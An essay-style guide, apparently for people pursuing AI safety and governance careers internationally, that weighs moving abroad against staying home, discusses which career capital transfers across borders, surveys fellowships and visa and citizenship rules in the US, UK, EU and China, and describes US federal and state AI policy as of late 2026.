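The first version of the student's sum counted a failed move as worth nothing, but people can go home. If the student finds out right after the detour whether they have a US role, and otherwise returns to the original 0.5 chance of a role at home, the break-even multiplier falls from 2.2 to about 1.1 at T = 20, and from 4.4 to about 3.3 at T = 8. At T = 6 it is still almost 9, because going home doesn't restore the lost years. It is worth checking whether the chance at home would still be 0.5, since contacts fade and employers there may not value experience abroad.

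A plan is also worth more if it can change when the forecasts do. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved one member's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, in only three months. A student on a five-year route could see many revisions of that size. If they left after two years, an unfinished medical degree would be of little use for AI work, while two years of research at home would leave them with publications and colleagues.

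The sum so far has also assumed that the work does good. *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation* warns that it is easy to make things worse by accident in AI policy, and advises newcomers to spend their first few years learning instead of pushing a particular proposal. It points to the unilateralist's curse, which means that when several people could each take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it. In the formula, harm makes d negative, and a more influential job multiplies that harm. If a newcomer abroad has a 20% chance of doing as much harm as they would otherwise do good, their expected contribution falls by 40%. The student's break-even multiplier at T = 20 then rises from 2.2 to 3.7, assuming that work at home carries no such risk.

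Errors also matter more when many people share them. If every newcomer reads the same advice and concludes that AGI will arrive by 2029, few will start slow careers in government, and the field will be short of senior officials if AGI arrives in 2045 instead. Each newcomer's choice may be reasonable, but all of their choices depend on one forecast, and Todd's scorecard shows that most forecasters can miss in the same direction. One of Lawsen's commenters wanted the community to estimate how many of its members should do PhDs, but Lawsen doubted that planning careers centrally was sensible. An individual can at least find out what others with similar skills are doing, and give some weight to a plan that would still work if the popular forecast were wrong.

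Loneliness, an insecure visa, or a partner who cannot work may lead someone to quit after a few years, so p(t) should fall over time for a plan the person would find hard to sustain. The academic who left the US did so partly because their wife was European. The sum leaves out personal losses that don't affect someone's work, which can include missing a parent's last years.

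## Career capital that crosses borders and career capital that does not

The career capital that researchers build at home counts for roughly as much abroad, but most of what people build in government or politics counts for less. People who plan to start at home and move later often overlook this difference, which affects whether and when those in government or politics should move.

### What a person can take along

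Technical skill transfers between countries most easily. Someone who can train a model or find the flaw in a safety test can do it anywhere, and an employer can check this with a work sample. Publications transfer almost as well. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* describes the research community as global and says that both credentials and connections transfer within it. That claim is about governance research, but it is at least as plausible for technical AI safety. Some research still has a mostly local audience. A paper on Brazil's telecoms regulator, for example, has most of its readers in Brazil, unlike a paper on how to verify an international agreement, which has readers in many capitals.

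Research also leaves more options open within a country. The same author thought that moving from research into policy or industry was easier than the reverse, and warned that returning to academia after a long absence is often difficult. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, a list from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes someone who wrote a master's thesis on interpretability, worked as an engineer at Intel and then turned to subjects such as export controls.

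Degrees cross borders, but employers in different countries want different ones. According to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, 41% of mid- and senior-level White House staff under President Biden had Ivy League degrees. That doesn't show that the degrees got them the jobs. Congressional offices often ask only for a bachelor's degree. Think tanks in continental Europe seem to want at least a graduate degree and often a PhD, and parts of the German civil service require a graduate degree in a relevant subject. A German-American who rose quickly as a congressional staffer with only a bachelor's degree might therefore be underqualified in Berlin.

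A language is valuable wherever employers need it. English is enough for most AI safety research, so a Brazilian's Portuguese is an advantage in Brasília but mostly not in Washington. Knowledge of a powerful country, however, keeps its value abroad because it can be scarcer there than at home. The European post describes expertise on China as very helpful for several foreign and security policy careers.

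Personal networks and knowledge of a country's institutions lose much of their value abroad. 80,000 Hours advises newcomers to US policy to ask whom they would meet in a job and how much they would learn about how people in Washington talk and think. By that standard, an intern who spends much of the day answering phones in a congressional office may gain more than someone in an AI job with fewer contacts, but little of what the intern learns would help in Canberra. Similarly, the European post says that a strong network and decent policy expertise in Berlin help someone get their next job there much more than they would in Washington. A referee who is unknown in Washington can do little to make policymakers there trust a newcomer.

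In Germany, experience in one kind of policy work can be hard to use in another, even within Berlin. The post describes civil service careers there as intended for life and quite separate from careers in think tanks and politics, with few people switching between them, so it recommends testing one's fit early. The author was not an expert on national civil services, so a German reader should check this with someone who works in a ministry.

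A reputation helps abroad only if people there can interpret it. Anyone who knows how hard it is to get a job at an EU institution will take one as a sign of competence, but being known for good judgement among forty colleagues in Warsaw won't help with a London recruiter who doesn't know any of them. Government service can also count against someone later, since the European post lists work for another government among the things that might complicate a US security clearance.

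Party affiliation is probably the least portable form of career capital. Congressional staff almost always pick a party and stay with it, and 80,000 Hours warns that a close association with one party can limit a career even within the US. Career civil servants don't face that choice. Someone who has spent five years working for a party in Madrid knows how legislatures work, but their party contacts are of little use in Washington.

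### Using European experience in Washington

Some people recommend EU AI policy as a first job even for those who expect to have more impact in the US or China later. They argue that Brussels seems to have more entry-level AI policy jobs and that the experience will count elsewhere.

The argument came up in the discussion of Nicolas (2022), *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* One commenter described a halo effect, in which colleagues who see an official as an expert on AI also trust that person on other technologies. Nicolas agreed, but replied that knowledge of a region and a network within it matter a lot and do not transfer. People who build prestige in Washington also build a network there, whereas people who build it in Brussels have to build a new network when they move. Another commenter called the claim that political capital transfers well between policy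 communities "overstated at best".

Nicolas thought that effective altruists were investing too little in Brussels, and the reply counts only against using it as preparation for Washington. Neither side had data on people who had moved from one to the other, but the reply is more convincing for some jobs than for others. A company that has to comply with EU law has much more use than a senator's office for someone who knows how the European Commission, the EU's executive, works. Nicolas names government affairs roles at top AI companies as one possible next step for EU staff.

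### Changing country and changing cause

The halo effect is about moving between subjects rather than countries, and a person can have either kind of flexibility without the other.

| | Easy to use in another country | Hard to use in another country |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to use on another cause | A software engineer or an operations manager | An EU official or a congressional aide |
| Hard to use on another cause | A machine learning safety researcher | A lawyer who specialises in one country's AI rules |

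The EU official is in the top right because officials deal with many subjects. *Main paths to impact in EU AI Policy* (JOMG_Monnet, 2022) describes career capital in technology policy as "highly transferable", mainly to other risky technologies such as biotechnology, and to some extent to animal welfare and foreign aid. According to Nicolas, this is because Commission staff move from one piece of legislation to the next, while parliamentary assistants handle several at once. The evidence was anecdotal and came from three people.

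More recent testimony partly supports this. In *More EAs should consider working for the EU* (2026), several current and former Commission staff write that officials can in theory change policy area fairly flexibly, but that in practice the first unit they join strongly influences their later roles. An official who starts in fisheries may need several moves to reach a role in AI.

The safety researcher has the opposite problem. Her interpretability papers would be worth almost as much in London as in Toronto, but a malaria charity would value her programming and care very little about the papers. The lawyer's position is less bad if the rules bind foreign companies, because those companies need legal advice too.

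The value of each kind of flexibility depends on what a person is unsure about. Someone who will certainly stay near their parents but doubts that AI is the most important problem can do well working in their own government. Someone who is sure about AI but might lose a visa is safer with research skills.

### Three sequences

Suppose again that a person's yearly impact rises tenfold over ten years, and that moving reduces it in proportion to the career capital they lose. A researcher who keeps 90% of their career capital is set back about half a year. A policy adviser who keeps a quarter is set back about six years, though one who moves after two years can lose only those two years of progress.

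These percentages are guesses, but they suggest that researchers can wait, while people who want a policy career abroad have a reason to go early. However, the Taiwanese student was advised that employers have more reason to want someone who arrives with rare skills, which is an argument against going early.

**Starting at home and moving later** lets a researcher keep their home network, save money and find out whether they like the work. It suits people who can publish from home. Leaving becomes hard as more of their career capital becomes local, and in Germany it may become hard as soon as they join the civil service.

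Some officials can work abroad without resigning. National governments second (temporarily lend) staff to the EU's diplomatic service, and the European post reports that this usually leads to faster promotion. The post's author knew of no similar secondments from the EU service to national governments, so a European diplomat may do better to start in their own capital. Returning can also be hard. The EU staff union Union Syndicale complains in *The future of EU staff mobility* that many employees on secondment from EU agencies leave for outside jobs instead of returning, partly because the agencies do little to welcome them back. The union contrasts this with the UN, which has a clear procedure for reintegrating staff. Anyone considering a secondment should ask for the terms of return in writing.

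**Training abroad and returning.** A degree or a few years of research abroad can give someone contacts in a hub while their contacts at home are still fresh. For a while, they can pursue a career in either place. Migration researchers have measured how returning scientists fare. The plan is riskiest for people who want policy jobs at home, because their competitors spend those years getting to know ministers' advisers.

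An entrance exam makes return easier because it doesn't depend on personal contacts. Any EU citizen with a bachelor's degree could enter the Commission's general competition for permanent officials in February 2026, wherever they had been working. But the previous competition was in 2019, so nobody could have planned a return around this one. The 2026 competition had 1,490 places on its reserve list, up from 147. Commission staff guessed that about 5% of applicants would reach the list and a third of those would get a job, so less than 2% of applicants would be hired.

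**Staying abroad** lets a researcher build local knowledge and contacts in one place, and apply for government jobs if they eventually gain citizenship. But they gradually give up the policy career they might have had at home. After ten years, former classmates may be running departments where the researcher knows nobody else, and a partner's job or a child's school can also make going back harder. The researcher can still return with most of their professional standing if someone at home will employ them.

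Moving abroad and back is less attractive if AI timelines are short. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who expect the most important AI policy decisions within three to five years choose short or part-time master's degrees over long doctorates, or apply for fellowships that quickly put them in contact with policymakers. Spending two years abroad and another year re-establishing themselves at home would use up most of that time.

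### Fellowships as a short stay abroad

A fellowship lasting a few months lets people build contacts in a hub before they decide whether to live there. Several current programmes publish something about where their alumni go:

- MATS, a research programme in AI alignment, governance and security, ran for 12 weeks in summer 2026 in Berkeley, London or remotely. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* offered a $15,000 stipend plus housing and travel, and reported that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security.
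- The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs three-month fellowships in London. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists the US, UK and EU governments and leading AI companies among its alumni's destinations, without percentages.
- ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, has supported more than 200 people. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names selected alumni at the British and American government AI safety institutes and at Mila, a Canadian research institute.
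- Anthropic's fellowship pairs researchers and engineers with mentors at the company. Anthropic reported that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and over 40% later joined the company full-time.
- The Horizon Fellowship places people in US policy jobs. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives a figure of over 90% of alumni moving into full-time policy and government roles.

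These figures don't show what the fellows would have done otherwise, because the programmes choose people who were already likely to succeed. MATS, for example, made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. The 80% who stayed in the field may also include some who went home. Still, the employers named in *Apply to MATS 9.0*, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, are mostly American or British. For many foreign fellows, a stay that was meant to be temporary could easily become the first step in emigrating.

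Of the 123 alumni who answered a 2025 MATS survey, 32 credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Answering was voluntary, so alumni who had done well are probably overrepresented. The skills and the reference should be useful in most places where AI safety researchers work, including the fellow's home country if it has AI safety employers.

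Policy fellowships vary more in how useful they are in other countries. GovAI also runs a Washington programme for people who want to enter the US AI policy field (*DC Summer Fellowship 2026*). AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI DC Summer Fellowship 2026* lists a $21,000 stipend and a requirement for US work authorisation, which rules out most people from abroad. GovAI's London programme is more realistic for them, and its alumni work under several governments. In summer 2026, MATS also offered London as a fallback for people who could not get a US visa (*MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*).

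*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine programmes, found that over 10% did another fellowship afterwards. The analyst thought this inefficient, though some people may need six months of support instead of three. Repeat fellowships are a bigger problem for someone who has to resign from a job at home or leave a family for each stay.

People can get some of the same benefits without going far. OpenAI's fellowship for outside researchers runs from September 2026 to February 2027, and *Safety Fellowship* lists its location as remote or Berkeley. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a research fellowship led by a local organisation, AI Safety South Africa. Its fellows presented their work at a closing showcase and met other researchers in the region, whom they would have been less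 likely to meet in Berkeley.

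## Who may hold the jobs

In the formula for expected impact, p(t) is the chance of holding a relevant role in a given year. Legal restrictions make this chance close to zero for some roles, however good the applicant is. Visa rules changed a great deal in 2026, especially in the US. The account below describes the rules as of early December 2026, and anyone about to apply should check the official pages again.

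### Jobs in and near the US government

Most federal jobs are closed to non-citizens. According to 80,000 Hours, green card holders (permanent residents) can take some staff jobs in Congress, although not being a citizen makes those jobs even harder to get. AI companies hire non-citizens, as do many think tanks and contractors such as RAND, which does research for federal agencies. However, some contract work requires a security clearance.

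An employer that hires non-citizens will not necessarily sponsor a visa, so applicants should ask before they spend a week on a work test.

### The H-1B lottery

The H-1B is the main US work visa for foreign professionals with a degree. The employer applies for it. The Department of Homeland Security puts the annual limit at 65,000 visas, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US universities. When employers register more people than that, the government holds a lottery.

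Every H-1B registration had the same chance of selection until February 2026, when a weighted system introduced by DHS (2025) took effect. Forum Together, an advocacy group, explains in *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026) that a job at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries and a job at the lowest gets one. The immigration service predicted that this would cut selections at the lowest level by 48% and raise them at the highest by 107%, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's guide, *2026 H-1B Employer Punch List* (2026).

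New graduates tend to be at the lowest wage level. But the levels compare an offer with local wages in the same occupation, so a junior researcher whom a frontier developer pays like a senior one can get three or four lottery entries, while a research assistant at a think tank may get only one. The new lottery therefore favours technical AI safety over AI governance, at least early in a career.

Universities, nonprofit research organisations and government research organisations are exempt from the lottery. A university lab may therefore be a more realistic first employer than a company. Some AI safety nonprofits may qualify too, depending on their legal status and how much research they do. The exemption depends on the employer, so a researcher who later moves to a company will usually have to enter the lottery.

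### Two six-figure fees

Two separate fees of about $100,000 have made the news, and in early December 2026 employers were paying neither.

President Trump imposed the first, a fee on new H-1B petitions, by proclamation in September 2025. It applied to petitions for people outside the US, but not for people already in the country switching from another visa. According to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*, a judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, but one in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. In September 2026, the president extended the fee for a year and another court blocked it. DHS suspended it while the litigation continues.

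The fee had a large effect while it lasted. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reports that the administration counted just over 700 petitions approved after payment. Employers exempt from the lottery still had to pay, and their new petitions for workers abroad fell by 91% in the first eight months, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarised in IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026).

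The second fee is only a proposal. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that goes through the lottery, even if the worker already lives in the US. That is more than three-quarters of the lowest salary GovAI advertised for its Washington research fellows. A frontier developer might pay that much for someone it badly wants, but few small nonprofits would do so for a junior analyst.

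Which fee matters depends on the applicant:

- Someone in Nairobi with an offer from a US university would face the first fee if the courts revived it, but not the second.
- A foreign student at Stanford with an offer from a company would face only the second.
- Someone in Nairobi with an offer from a company could face both.

Other proposals would affect people after they get the visa. An H-1B worker who loses a job currently has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, and DHS has drafted a rule to abolish that period. The rule would be a particular risk for staff at a nonprofit whose grant might not be renewed. The Department of Labor also wants to raise the minimum wage for entry-level H-1B jobs from about the 17th percentile of comparable local wages to the 34th.

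### Studying in the US first

Many foreigners start their US careers through Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them work in their field for up to 12 months on a student visa. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics can usually stay for up to three years.

The extra two years allow more attempts at the H-1B lottery. If, for illustration, the chance of selection were 20% a year, a computer science graduate who entered three times would have a 49% chance of being selected at least once, while a public policy graduate who could enter only once would have a 20% chance. Someone who wants to work on AI governance in the US may therefore do better with a technical degree, even if a policy degree is more relevant.

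DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), a proposal from October, would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. In *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, Shen (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, pointing out that the university would have to pay and that one student could trigger several charges by doing an internship, then a job, then an extension. Universities might pass the cost on or stop approving OPT.

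Internships during a degree have already become harder for foreign students to arrange. Under guidance from August 2026, they can do one as part of their course only if the degree requires one of every student. Harvard and MIT, among others, have paused some approvals.

Another rule would have given students a fixed date by which to leave. Many graduates would then have needed an extension of stay as well as a work permit, which could have delayed or interrupted their employment, according to Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026). A federal court blocked the rule the day before it was due to start, but George Mason University (2026) warns its students that the decision was not final.

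A student who starts a two-year master's in autumn 2027 will look for work in 2029, and nobody knows what OPT will cost by then. The degree should be worth having even if the student has to leave the US right after graduating.

### The O-1, green cards and citizenship

The O-1 visa is for people with "extraordinary ability" and has no lottery or annual limit. Scientists without a major international award have to meet at least three of eight criteria, which include published research, judging other people's work and a high salary. A researcher with several well-cited papers may qualify within a few years of graduating, but qualifying is harder for a policy adviser whose best work is in confidential memos.

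A green card lets someone change employers freely. The wait for one depends heavily on country of birth, because US law limits how many employment-based green cards people born in any one country can receive each year. People born in India can wait more than a decade, and people born in China also face long queues, even if they have since become citizens of another country.

Permanent residents can usually apply for citizenship after five years, or after three if they are married to a US citizen. The European post's estimate of six to ten years from arrival to citizenship is therefore plausible for a Dane but much too short for many Indians. Someone who expects only eight more useful years should give a federal career little weight when deciding whether to emigrate.

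### Security clearances and ties to China

A security clearance is permission to see classified information. Intelligence jobs require one, as do many defence jobs and some other national security jobs, and normally only US citizens can get one. The background check can take many months. Current use of illegal drugs generally disqualifies an applicant. This includes marijuana, which is illegal under federal law even in states that allow it.

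Ties to China can also count against an applicant. In 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that a long stay in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make a security clearance harder to get. A job at Huawei, SenseTime or Z.ai might do the same, because the US restricts trade with all three. 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit to China might exclude someone from some Western government jobs.

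The evidence is mixed, though. The Boren Awards, which fund study abroad for Americans who hope to work for the federal government, list China among their preferred destinations. The type of experience also matters. Someone who reported from Beijing for a foreign newspaper will probably have less trouble than someone who worked for an organisation linked to the Chinese government.

Scrutiny extends beyond classified work. 80,000 Hours advises Chinese nationals to think carefully about the political situation before they try to become China analysts at US think tanks. Expertise on China is scarce in Washington, but spending time in China, the best way to acquire it, may rule someone out of the jobs that need it most. An American student who wants one of those jobs would benefit from talking to people who hold them before accepting a place at a university in Beijing.

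### The United Kingdom

Britain has no lottery for skilled-worker visas. An employer with a sponsor licence can hire a foreigner on a Skilled Worker visa if the job meets skill and salary requirements, and GovAI's London salaries, which start at £84,000, are well above the general minimum. The Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer, but most applicants need an endorsement from a recognised body in their field. Some recent graduates of leading foreign universities can also come without an offer, on the High Potential Individual visa. A foreigner offered a job in London is therefore much more likely to be able to take it than one offered a job in San Francisco.

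Students from some countries, including China, must pass security vetting before they can take a postgraduate course in AI or another subject with military uses. They should apply early, because they can lose their place if the decision comes late.

Most UK civil service posts are open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens, and to some Europeans who settled in Britain before Brexit. Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian citizens can therefore apply for many jobs that are usually closed to Brazilian and Japanese citizens. Commonwealth citizens still need the right to work in Britain, and not every department sponsors visas. Reserved posts, mainly in security and intelligence, are open only to UK nationals.

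The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, has been more flexible. In its job adverts, it has encouraged people to apply even if they don't meet the standard nationality rules. Clearance can still be an obstacle, because the Security Check level normally requires about five years' residence in the UK. Before resigning from a job at home, a foreigner should ask the recruiter which level the post requires and whether the institute can make an exception.

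### The European Union

Jobs in the EU institutions are generally open only to EU citizens, but citizens of any member state can apply on the same terms.

Most permanent officials at the European Commission get in through a competition. Successful candidates go on a reserve list, from which departments recruit. The list for the 2026 entry-level competition, known as AD5, had 1,490 places, ten times as many as in 2019. Most people on the 2019 list seem to have got jobs, but *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by Commission staff, predicted that only about a third of those on the 2026 list would.

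The longer list therefore makes success only about three times as likely, if the number of applicants stays the same. In 2019, about 25,000 people applied and about 0.6% got a job. The estimate for the longer list is that just under 2% of the same number would be hired. If 75,000 applied, the chance would fall to about 0.7%. The staff expected substantially more applicants than in 2019.

Specialist competitions attract fewer applicants and usually require a particular degree, along with either three years or six to seven years of work experience. An engineer or a lawyer may therefore do better to wait for one.

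For people in their twenties, the more common way in is the Blue Book traineeship, a five-month paid internship at the Commission. The same staff guessed that more than 70% of colleagues under 30 had started that way, but that only 10 to 20% of each group of trainees got to stay. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for the competition, because trainees have already been through one selection. Trainees are most likely to stay if they have a year or two of work experience and a background in law, economics or a technical field. They can also hear about temporary jobs, which make up about a third of Commission posts and which the Commission often advertises only internally.

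The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's rules for frontier developers, has hired many of its specialists as contract agents. It has advertised some of these jobs publicly, so applicants can get one without an exam or contacts in Brussels. Contract agents normally have to be EU citizens, and most such contracts at the Commission are limited to six years in total. This suits a machine learning engineer who wants to spend a few years in government, but anyone who wants to stay for life will still have to pass a competition.

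People from outside the EU can work for think tanks and companies in Brussels if they get a Belgian work permit. Some can also become EU citizens fairly quickly. Spain lets citizens of Latin American countries apply for naturalisation after two years of legal residence instead of the usual ten, though the decision on the application takes more time. Moving to Spain first may well be the quickest way for lamparita to work for a government with power over frontier developers.

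### China

China made it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to come in October 2025 by launching the K visa, which is meant to give them longer stays and more flexibility. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies and academic labs are also trying to recruit more foreigners for technical jobs. It lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Tencent and Alibaba's Qwen team among the companies that may have relevant work, and recommends first building a track record at a leading university or major technology company in any country.

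Language is the main barrier to working in China. Without strong Chinese, it is hard to be productive or get promoted. Foreign scientists there also say adapting to the local culture is difficult.

Citizenship matters most in jobs close to the government. These include many jobs in AI governance research, because the universities and think tanks that do it usually have state backing. Citizenship matters much less for work on cooperation between China and the West, where a mix of nationalities can be an advantage. A foreigner interested in Chinese AI policy may therefore do better at an organisation outside China, although that also has risks. In 2021 China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a leading European think tank on the country, in retaliation for Western sanctions.

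Chinese citizens who go abroad can find it hard to work for their government later. Studying abroad for more than six months may disqualify them from certain public-sector jobs, such as some police posts. China also doesn't recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese researcher who becomes an American to qualify for a federal job loses Chinese citizenship. That would probably rule out work close to the Chinese government, and family in China could still delay or prevent a US security clearance. Chinese citizens who are unsure where they want to settle have good reason to put off naturalisation. India doesn't allow dual citizenship either, but its former citizens can get a permit to live and work there.

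### Remote work and offices outside the US

A person who works from home for an American nonprofit doesn't need a US visa. But the employer must be able to pay them legally, often as a contractor, which can mean no pension, sick pay or protection against dismissal. Remote work is most practical for research and writing. It is unsuitable for classified work, and a policy adviser in Jakarta will miss most of the important informal conversations in Washington.

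Frontier developers also have offices in other countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have offices in London, Zurich and Tokyo. These jobs require a British, Swiss or Japanese work permit, so applicants avoid the H-1B lottery. However, some overseas offices mainly do sales or customer support, and a job there may involve no safety work.

A job at a company's overseas office can also lead to one in the US. The L-1 visa lets companies transfer managers and people with specialised knowledge of the business once they have worked for the company abroad for a year. The visa has no lottery, but it ties the employee to that company. If a US developer can't bring a researcher to San Francisco this year, the researcher could ask to start in London and transfer later.

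### Access by role and nationality

| Role | Citizens of the place | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Open, but some jobs need a clearance | Mostly closed until naturalisation |
| US Congress staff | Open | Green card holders can get some jobs |
| US university or nonprofit research organisation | Open | Often open, with no H-1B lottery if the employer is exempt |
| US frontier developer | Open | Open with an H-1B, O-1 or L-1 visa |
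| UK civil service | Open, subject to clearance | Irish and Commonwealth citizens can apply for most jobs; others have few options |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open, subject to clearance | Sometimes open, but clearance may require years of UK residence |
| UK company or nonprofit | Open | Open with a Skilled Worker, Global Talent or similar visa |
| EU institutions, including the AI Office | Open to citizens of every member state | Generally closed |
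| Brussels think tank or company | Open to citizens of every member state | Open with a Belgian work permit |
| Chinese university or think tank working on AI governance | Open | Difficult, especially close to the government |
| Chinese AI company, technical work | Open | Open with a visa, but most jobs need strong Chinese |
| Remote research for a foreign nonprofit | Open | Open if the employer can legally pay the person |

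## The countries that host the leading developers: the United States and China

Someone who can legally take a job still needs to know how much influence it offers. A government has direct influence over AI developers on its own soil because it can inspect them, make them apply for a licence, sue them, fund them or limit what they sell without another country's consent. A developer's employees also have direct influence because they can change a model before its release. Most jobs with direct influence are in the US and China.

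The impact of a government job depends on whether the government uses its powers. In late 2026, the US government is still deciding how far to use them, while China already requires some checks that are voluntary in the US.

### The case for working in Washington

80,000 Hours calls the US federal government probably the most consequential AI regulator in the world, because of its power over chips as well as companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, can stop American companies from selling advanced chips abroad. An official there can therefore affect how fast Chinese companies train models, which almost no other regulator can do.

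The claim that junior staff matter is most convincing for Congress, where 80,000 Hours reports that a strong performer can rise from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. Committee staff usually have more say over legislation than a single member's staff, because every bill has to pass through a committee. The claim is much weaker for the civil service, where 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level agency job because promotion takes too long.

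US opioid policy illustrates the argument that good ideas need people to implement them. Congress passed major laws on opioids in 2016 and 2018, but deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws mostly dealt with prescriptions, but illegally made fentanyl was causing the increase. AI rules could fail in the same way if nobody in government understands how the technology is changing.

80,000 Hours also describes the drawbacks. Even a past donation to one party can shut someone out of political appointments while the other party holds the White House. Congressional aides can lose their jobs when their boss loses an election. Policies can also be reversed. President Biden's administration extended restrictions on a few named Chinese companies into broad controls on advanced chips, and President Trump's rolled the broad controls back in 2025, which would have undone much of the work of an official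 who had spent three years on them.

Policy work can also do harm. A clumsy advocate can tie AI safety to one political camp, making it easier for the other to dismiss. Officials can reassure the public about a danger that nobody has dealt with, or suppress a technology that would have been very beneficial. They may never find out whether a policy they worked on helped.

### Federal policy in late 2026

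So far the US government has relied mostly on cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Department of Commerce, tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. It does this under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

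President Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that he delayed it after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. A few phone calls apparently had more influence than the work of many officials. But that work was not wasted, because the order Trump signed less than two weeks later still included testing before release.

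In October the president set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is meant to implement an accord between the White House and six frontier developers, and may let the industry set up a body to regulate itself (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter, started a 120-day clock and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The 120 days end around mid-February 2027.

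The administration's position is not settled. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a Cabinet so divided over AI that reconciling its factions is part of the task force's job. In the June order, Trump refused to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledged that advanced AI raises new national security issues.

Congress may go further than the president. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the developer could challenge the decision in court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute is over who would run the safety tests. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would create a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and require independent audits of the largest developers, according to a press release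 on Capitol Releases. Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

The binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers come from the states.

| Measure | What it asks of the largest developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks; report serious safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Law since September 2025 |
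| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Law |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus independent audits | The legislature passed it in 2026 |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Early government access to models | In force, but voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a safety plan; submit to audits; report incidents | House bill |
| Senate draft | Design products to prevent catastrophes; accept that the government could block a release | No published text as of mid-September 2026 |

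Opponents have tried several times to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. In a White House order that December, the president directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for a national framework that would forbid state laws that conflict with it. The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

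The bills in Congress are a bigger threat to state laws, because a federal statute can override them outright. A House draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a later version of part of that draft, narrowed the override after seven weeks of comments. The Senate draft would also override state laws.

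A state employee could therefore see years of work disappear. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the June draft closely tracked the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and used California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Whoever wrote that deadline in Sacramento may have shaped a national rule. State governments also have small staffs with little technical expertise, so one capable person can make a large difference. Americans who live in California or New York therefore have a strong reason to consider a job close to home before moving to Washington.

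### What a junior post is worth now

With so much undecided, an aide who understands AI can influence details that would be hard to change later, such as what counts as an incident or who carries out the tests. A job can also become more influential while someone holds it. As a made-up example, suppose a serious finding by a CAISI tester has a 10% chance of making a developer fix or delay a model while testing is voluntary, and would have a 50% chance if the government could block releases. If there is a 20% chance that Congress grants this power, the average chance is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. The job's expected impact is then nearly twice what it would be if testing were certain to stay voluntary.

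Getting a government job in time is difficult. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) argues that slow hiring, pay caps and rules that force officials to sell investments make it hard for the government to compete for AI talent. Someone who applies to an agency this month may start after the task force's 120 days are over. An aide who starts in Congress in spring 2027 would work on the next set of bills, but the task force may already have narrowed the choices.

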